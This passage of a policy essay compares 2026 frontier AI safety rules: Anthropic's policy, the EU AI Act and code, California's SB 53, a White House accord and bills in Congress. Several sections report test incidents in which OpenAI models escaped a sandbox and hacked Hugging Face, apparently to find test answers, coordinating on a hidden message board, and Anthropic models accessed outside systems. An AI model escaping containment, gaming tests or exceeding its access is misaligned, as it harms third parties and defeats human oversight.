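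Anthropic did not publicise the decision much, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages two days later. The prospectus was a more reliable place for it in one respect, because American investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while the safety policy carries no such penalty of its own.

Outside scrutiny had become somewhat stronger by then, though Anthropic still controlled much of it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR, although the company removed nothing. For the November reviews, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

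Anthropic has also taken steps that its policy did not require. In the autumn its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', which a 2026 White House accord also encourages across the industry. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work. He called for laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

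Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first version of the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay suggests it may sometimes do more than that. But the policy did not require the delay, so rivals and the public have no assurance that Anthropic will do the same next time. The 2025 version of the policy would probably have made the November announcement much more burdensome, because Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards in place before training or deploying models that crossed the threshold.

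## Two laws built on voluntary commitments: the European Union and California

Anthropic redefined its research threshold four months before declaring the threshold met, and no regulator had a say in the change. Two laws now give governments some power over such promises. The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of capable models and accepts a voluntary code as one way to meet them. California's law, usually called SB 53, lets each large developer write its own safety rules and allows the state to fine those that break them.

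### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and it applies to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes two tiers. If training a model took at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, its developer must keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer has four more duties:

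- evaluate the model;
- assess the risks it poses and reduce them;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also place a model below 10<sup>25</sup> in the upper tier. This is useful because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can make a small model as capable as an older large one.

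The four duties are loosely worded. A developer must evaluate its model, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or what result would be too dangerous. It leaves those details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as if a flour law required millers to add enough folic acid and left the dose to another document.

### A voluntary code inside a compulsory law

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is meant only for the few in the upper tier. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code and following it. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means that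 they meet them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

An AI company that stays out of the European code must still comply with the law and gives up only a convenient way to prove that it does, whereas a New Zealand baker who stayed out of the bakers' code had no duty to fortify anything. Companies also had a reason to join the European code, because they expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

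Twenty-one organisations have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not signed. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

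The safety chapter is much more specific than the Act. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also calls for outside evaluations of companies' models, which the Act does not require. Companies objected to that addition. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the drafting group on reducing technical risks, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". In the final version, a company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could be easy to claim, since the company does the searching.

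### The EU's first months of enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those do not settle its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a company can also be fined for ignoring a request for documents or sending misleading ones.

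The new powers came just after the incidents that would test them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and put them in an isolated part of its network. The models found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing.

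Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. If he is right, the EU had received no incident report by then, although OpenAI had signed a code with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, a lawyer for such companies, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of upper-tier models got extra questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lists the subjects as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic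 had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

The Commission has also toughened its language. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their house in order and said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, though, its only known enforcement actions were requests for information, with no public fine or recall.

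The Commission may not have power over the incidents it is asking about. The Act exempts research and testing, and some lawyers argue that this covers models that escape during a test. If they are right, a company has far fewer obligations to the EU for a model still in the laboratory than for a less dangerous one on the market. The Commission could respond in the OpenAI case that one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

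About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the spring, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is small for a regulator, but it is less of a worry because the upper tier contains perhaps twenty models from a handful of companies. The office mainly needs access to the companies' internal work and people who can understand it.

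Later amendments have mostly left this part of the Act alone. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. It also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. It does not depend on the member states, only eight of which had told the Commission by March 2026 which national office would be its contact point, a step due the previous August.

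### The California bill that failed

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The 2024 bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, report incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut a model down. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The bill would also have prohibited some deployments and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026).

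CSIS reports that the EU's legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown power or duties for computing providers, both of which the bill included, and that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and some technology executives dismissed the risks it addressed as science fiction. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Others thought that only the federal government should regulate AI models, and Representative Ro Khanna still does.

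Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a good argument for a broader law, but the law he signed a year later uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and saves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it leaves small developers even freer. Newsom probably cared more about the burden of the duties than about which models they covered.

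The objection that the risks were hypothetical held up for less than two years. The argument that Congress should act instead is harder to dismiss in principle, but Congress has still not passed a law.

### SB 53 and the company's own rules

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of its advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

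The central duty is short. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, in the words of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The framework explains how the company sets its danger thresholds and deals with the risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law's other main requirements are these:

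- Every frontier developer, large or small, publishes a report with each new or substantially changed model, covering such things as its intended uses.
- Large developers update their frameworks every year. If they make an important change, they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another schedule that they set.
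- Developers report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Companies may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law's text in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

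Legislators did not specify what a good framework contains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that promises five tests and runs four therefore breaks the law, even though it runs more tests than a company that complies by promising one and running it. The equivalent for flour would be to let each mill choose its dose of folic acid and print it on the bag, and to fine the mill only if the bag contained less.

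SB 53 protects the delivered share, the ratio of the actual dose to the promised dose, but lets the company set the promised dose. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because every specific commitment adds to what the state can punish. Strong promises can still help a company attract cautious customers or staff, but its lawyers will prefer vague ones.

The bill was stronger before its last amendments. In July 2025 legislators added annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own frameworks, with a delay to let an auditing industry grow. They removed the requirement before the final vote, and companies now only have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) blames lobbying by the technology industry for weakening the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*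 (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who counts as a whistleblower. The main protections now cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices something wrong may not qualify. SB 1047's protections would have covered contractors as well.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its attack on Hugging Face, although most people would expect an AI safety law to cover such an event. The law covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some dangerously deceptive behaviour, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Wiener believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill, would have covered it. He is hardly neutral, since he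 wrote both bills and is running for Congress, but SB 1047 would have required reports in more circumstances.

The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them and to let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The researchers found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had discovered a hidden message board and that 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An auditor with a legal mandate might not have had to accept those limits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation.

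The clearest accusation of a breach concerns OpenAI's own framework. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI said in it that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

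OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices line up with regulations. This is a reasonable defence for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "critical", the older framework's highest level, but a poor one for loss of control, which that framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assessed that risk privately, but it created the tiers itself, and a regulator could fairly expect to see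 them. No court has ruled on the accusation.

The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's website to make its case, much as American campaigners could find unfortified tortillas by reading the labels. SB 53 works best for promises to publish something, where anyone can check whether the company did. It is less effective for promises about what happens inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

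Much of the information the state does receive is not public. CalMatters reported that people cannot obtain companies' incident reports through public records requests, and that the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. For now, even the legislators who oversee the law seem to know little about compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

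Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in their Carnegie Endowment study, published in November 2026. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. In their view, legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait, so it makes sense to begin by requiring companies to disclose what they know. By this reasoning, a quiet first year is not a failure if the state learns from it. But they list basic choices California must still make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want better outside evaluation of models, a plan for AI that fully automates AI research, and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

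Several of the study's contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. These jobs give them useful knowledge of how the law works and some reason to view its design favorably.

The state has begun to respond. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and a related measure created a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). He also ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*,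 2026).

On 18 November, Governor Newsom's office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards specify what a framework must contain, the state, rather than developers, will start setting the level of protection.

### New York and Illinois

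New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The final law is close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and a similar duty to publish a safety framework. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Early versions also protected whistleblowers and required outside evaluations, but New York dropped both provisions, the second after fierce opposition.

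Illinois kept the audits in S.B. 315, a law it approved in 2026 that requires developers to use outside evaluators. The law will be the first American test of whether compulsory audits find problems that companies leave out of their own reports.

### Coverage, dose and enforcement compared

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the heaviest duties begin | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a decision by the AI Office | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue |
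| Who decides whether safeguards are good enough | The company first, but the AI Office can demand more | The company |
| Outside evaluation | In the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company discloses whether it used any |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Government access to the model | The AI Office can demand it | No general power |
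| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU's law covers more models than California's. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group, of about fifteen models trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations and three trained with more. On those figures, about eighteen models would fall in the EU's upper tier and only three, made by OpenAI and xAI, would exceed California's threshold. The Californian number is probably higher, because Epoch has to estimate the figures for many models and SB 53 also counts the computing used to improve a model after its first training run. The difference between the two laws matters less than these counts suggest, because the models California misses are mostly less capable or older.

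The European law gives regulators more formal control over the dose of safety, since the AI Office can find a company's safeguards inadequate, while California can only find that a company did not follow its own plan. But nobody yet knows how much the AI Office will demand, and the European code, like California's law, leaves companies to write much of their own safety framework.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but only $1 million per violation in California, or about 26 minutes of revenue. It could skip an expensive test and treat the California fine as a minor cost. A finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt more than the fine, especially if the company was trying to win over investors or government customers.

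Neither law deals well with what happens before a model is released. Because of the European exemption for research and the Californian exclusion for evaluations, the same incident may have fallen outside both laws.

### Do these laws only copy what companies already do?

Some critics fear that laws of this kind will lock in immature testing methods. Nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and a test that looks sensible one year may be useless the next. John Bailey of AEI thinks compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

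SB 53 largely avoids the problem, since a company can replace an outdated test by changing its framework, and the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. The European code can also change without a new act of parliament. But California's legislators wrote a detailed definition of a reportable incident into SB 53 in September 2025, and ten months later it did not cover the most important incident so far. The industry had feared that the law would become too strict, but it had become too lax. Fortification laws go out of date too, as Denmark's iodine dose did.

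Other critics say, with a lot of evidence, that the laws achieve little because they write down what companies were already doing. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirrored industry practice. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a law that would make large developers publish a safety framework and test results, with secrets removed, and SB 53 is much the same. Researchers at Oxford found that companies' published frameworks already closely matched the European code. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

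A law that copies existing practice is easier to pass and obey, as the American folic acid rule was. A law that changes little at first can also matter later, when companies want to drop the practice, as Ireland's food companies did after the government shelved its mandate.

By this standard, SB 53 is weak. Anthropic withdrew its strictest promise in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and the law did not prevent it. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. In California, a company that wants to lower its standards has to publish the new ones and explain why. In Europe, it would also have to persuade the AI Office that they still satisfy the Act.

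The laws have nonetheless produced at least one new promise, OpenAI's commitment to assess its models for loss of control. Its Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the European code includes but SB 53 does not. By putting that risk in the framework that California requires, OpenAI may have given the state the power to enforce a European standard. Brookings, another think tank, sees a further benefit in SB 53's yearly updates and regular summaries to the state, because they give officials a continuing view of each company instead of a single document.

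## The White House commitment of 2026 and the bills in Congress

The incidents that European and Californian law did not catch in the summer of 2026 also put pressure on the US federal government. Its first response was another voluntary commitment on AI safety, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would set binding rules, but none has become law.

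### What led to the commitment

By September OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Whistleblowers had also come forward. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before its models began hacking outside systems.

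In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for a law establishing government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. They acknowledged that companies had become more open, but wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Several of the developers who came to the White House had called for a slower pace of frontier AI development, most vocally Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In a leaked prospectus, reported the day before the meeting, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

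### What the companies signed

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". His title sounds narrower than the document is, because "super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

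webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
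2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would carry out the four steps whether or not a law required them.

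The commitment has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving consumers and is therefore one of the agencies more likely to pursue a broken public promise.

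### How it differs from the 2023 pledges

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Models covered | Only those more powerful than existing ones | Frontier models in general |
| Looking for dangers | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Check on whether the company does what it promised | None | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
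| Protecting model weights | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Sharing information on dangers with government | "Work toward" it | Not among the four layers |
| Public reports on models | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Marking AI-generated content; research on risks to society; AI for major problems | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| How long it lasts | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date |

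The 2026 commitment covers fewer subjects than the 2023 pledges but does more to check that companies keep their word. Under those pledges, outsiders could judge a company only by what it published. An auditor with access to staff, records and unreleased models could find out much more. Monitoring during training also covers the period when the summer's break-ins happened, which was not clearly covered by the earlier promise to test models before release.

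However, the four layers don't require the auditor to publish anything, and each company chooses its own auditor. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, although California can fine a company that falls short of its own plan. The White House commitment requires the board committee to see that the company fixes problems, but it doesn't require the company to hold back a model until they are fixed.

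The number of signers fell from 16 to 6, but coverage shrank less than that because some of the 2023 signers barely develop models. All the 2026 signers except xAI had signed the earlier pledges. Amazon and Microsoft, which both train their own models, signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

### What has happened since

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force days after the White House meeting (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The period ends around 12 February 2027.

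The task force soon went beyond the text of the commitment. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The September document did not require such warnings. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what it would do to a company that reported late.

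It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

On 3 December the task force met the companies again and they agreed on dates, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch how safely its models behave |
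| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping the commitment |

The White House named SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September list had xAI.

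These deadlines make the commitment easier to check, because by New Year anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. The January deadlines are softer. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. New Zealand's bakers had a stricter code and still delivered less than a third of the folic acid that full fortification would have.

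### Arguments over self-regulation

Trump's own argument for self-regulation was practical. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. "They're very complex." He had a point, since the companies have most of the expertise. But the document he had just signed depends on outside auditors getting into the models, so he can't have thought it impossible.

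David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's comment to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", so even the signers did not present it as a complete answer.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the framework was a positive step in many ways but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

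Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. Congress had been debating AI for years without passing a law on frontier models. The companies agreed in September to hire auditors and have until the end of December to do it. Even a bill that passed tomorrow would take longer to have any effect. That is a good reason to accept the promise now, but not to reject a law that would take over later.

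House Speaker Mike Johnson made a different argument against legislating. He said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". The risk of obsolescence is a reason not to write technical details into a statute. It matters less for a law that creates a regulator and lets it update those details, as the bills now before Congress would.

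Critics argue that the companies have the wrong incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that AI risks would fall only with regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people". The same externality problem made bakers reluctant to fortify bread. Shortly before the accord, Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by Brookings, that someone has to make sure AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

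Courts can hold AI companies liable without a new law from Congress. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If they win, AI companies will have a financial reason to contain their models. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and does little good if the harm is more than the company can pay for.

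### What the companies want

The companies say they want common standards, but disagree about how much power the government should have. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Anthropic has gone further in public, with Amodei calling for laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Anthropic's private lobbying was more cautious. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the leading House bill at the time. He thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder, and that passing a weak law could forestall a stronger one. Hashim edits Transformer, a publication that favours strict regulation, but other safety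 advocates also criticised the draft.

There is also a proposal for an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. Such a body could do much more than regular meetings can, because it could set one standard for every company and punish those that missed it. But FINRA is only partly self-regulation. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its rules and penalties, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so they cannot escape a fine by resigning and carrying on in business. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body whenever its standards became inconvenient, so the model needs an act of Congress to work as it does in finance.

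### The FRONTIER Act

The first serious bill was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a compromise between the parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with other members of both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill aims to set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting.

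The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California. The duties grow with the size of the company, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations has to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also has to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The bill has a third tier for "very large" developers, and the government would license the organisations that verify their work.

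Developers would have to publish a report before or at a model's release but would not need approval, though the government would have emergency powers. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Because the penalty accrues daily, a company that broke the federal rule for a year could owe $365 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is about 1.8 percent of revenue. California's maximum fine would equal 26 minutes of the same company's revenue, while the European maximum is 3 percent.

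Some safety campaigners supported the July bill in statements published by Capitol Releases. One praised its emergency powers and independent oversight. Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now credited the sponsors with listening to outside groups, but said federal pre-release standards for frontier models would ideally have passed a year earlier.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version, like the other two main proposals, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. But it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for verification. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says she is still talking to him.

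### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, would go further by creating a licensing system for advanced models, requiring companies to get approval before release. Independent verification organisations would examine the models, as in the revised FRONTIER Act. A company that could not get approval would lose the sales from the model, which could easily cost it more than a fine.

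Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the administration is already stricter in practice than its talk of self-policing implies, and companies have more to gain from a law that spells out how approval works.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with formal backers from both parties. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, wrote the discussion draft with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

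| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | Independent auditors | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required, but the government can block a model | Required | Model must meet government standards, and the government can block it |
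| Main consequence for the company | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Loss of a blocked model | No release without approval | Blocked or halted models, and liability for harm to third parties |
| State law | Overridden in three areas | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay |

The SAFE AI Act best fits the incidents that started the debate. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a law triggered only by release would have applied too late. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed the irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face.

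It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies limit how quickly their models' abilities grow or the resources they use to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. When Anthropic reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research in November, its policy did not require it to slow down, but the government could have required it to if this bill had been law.

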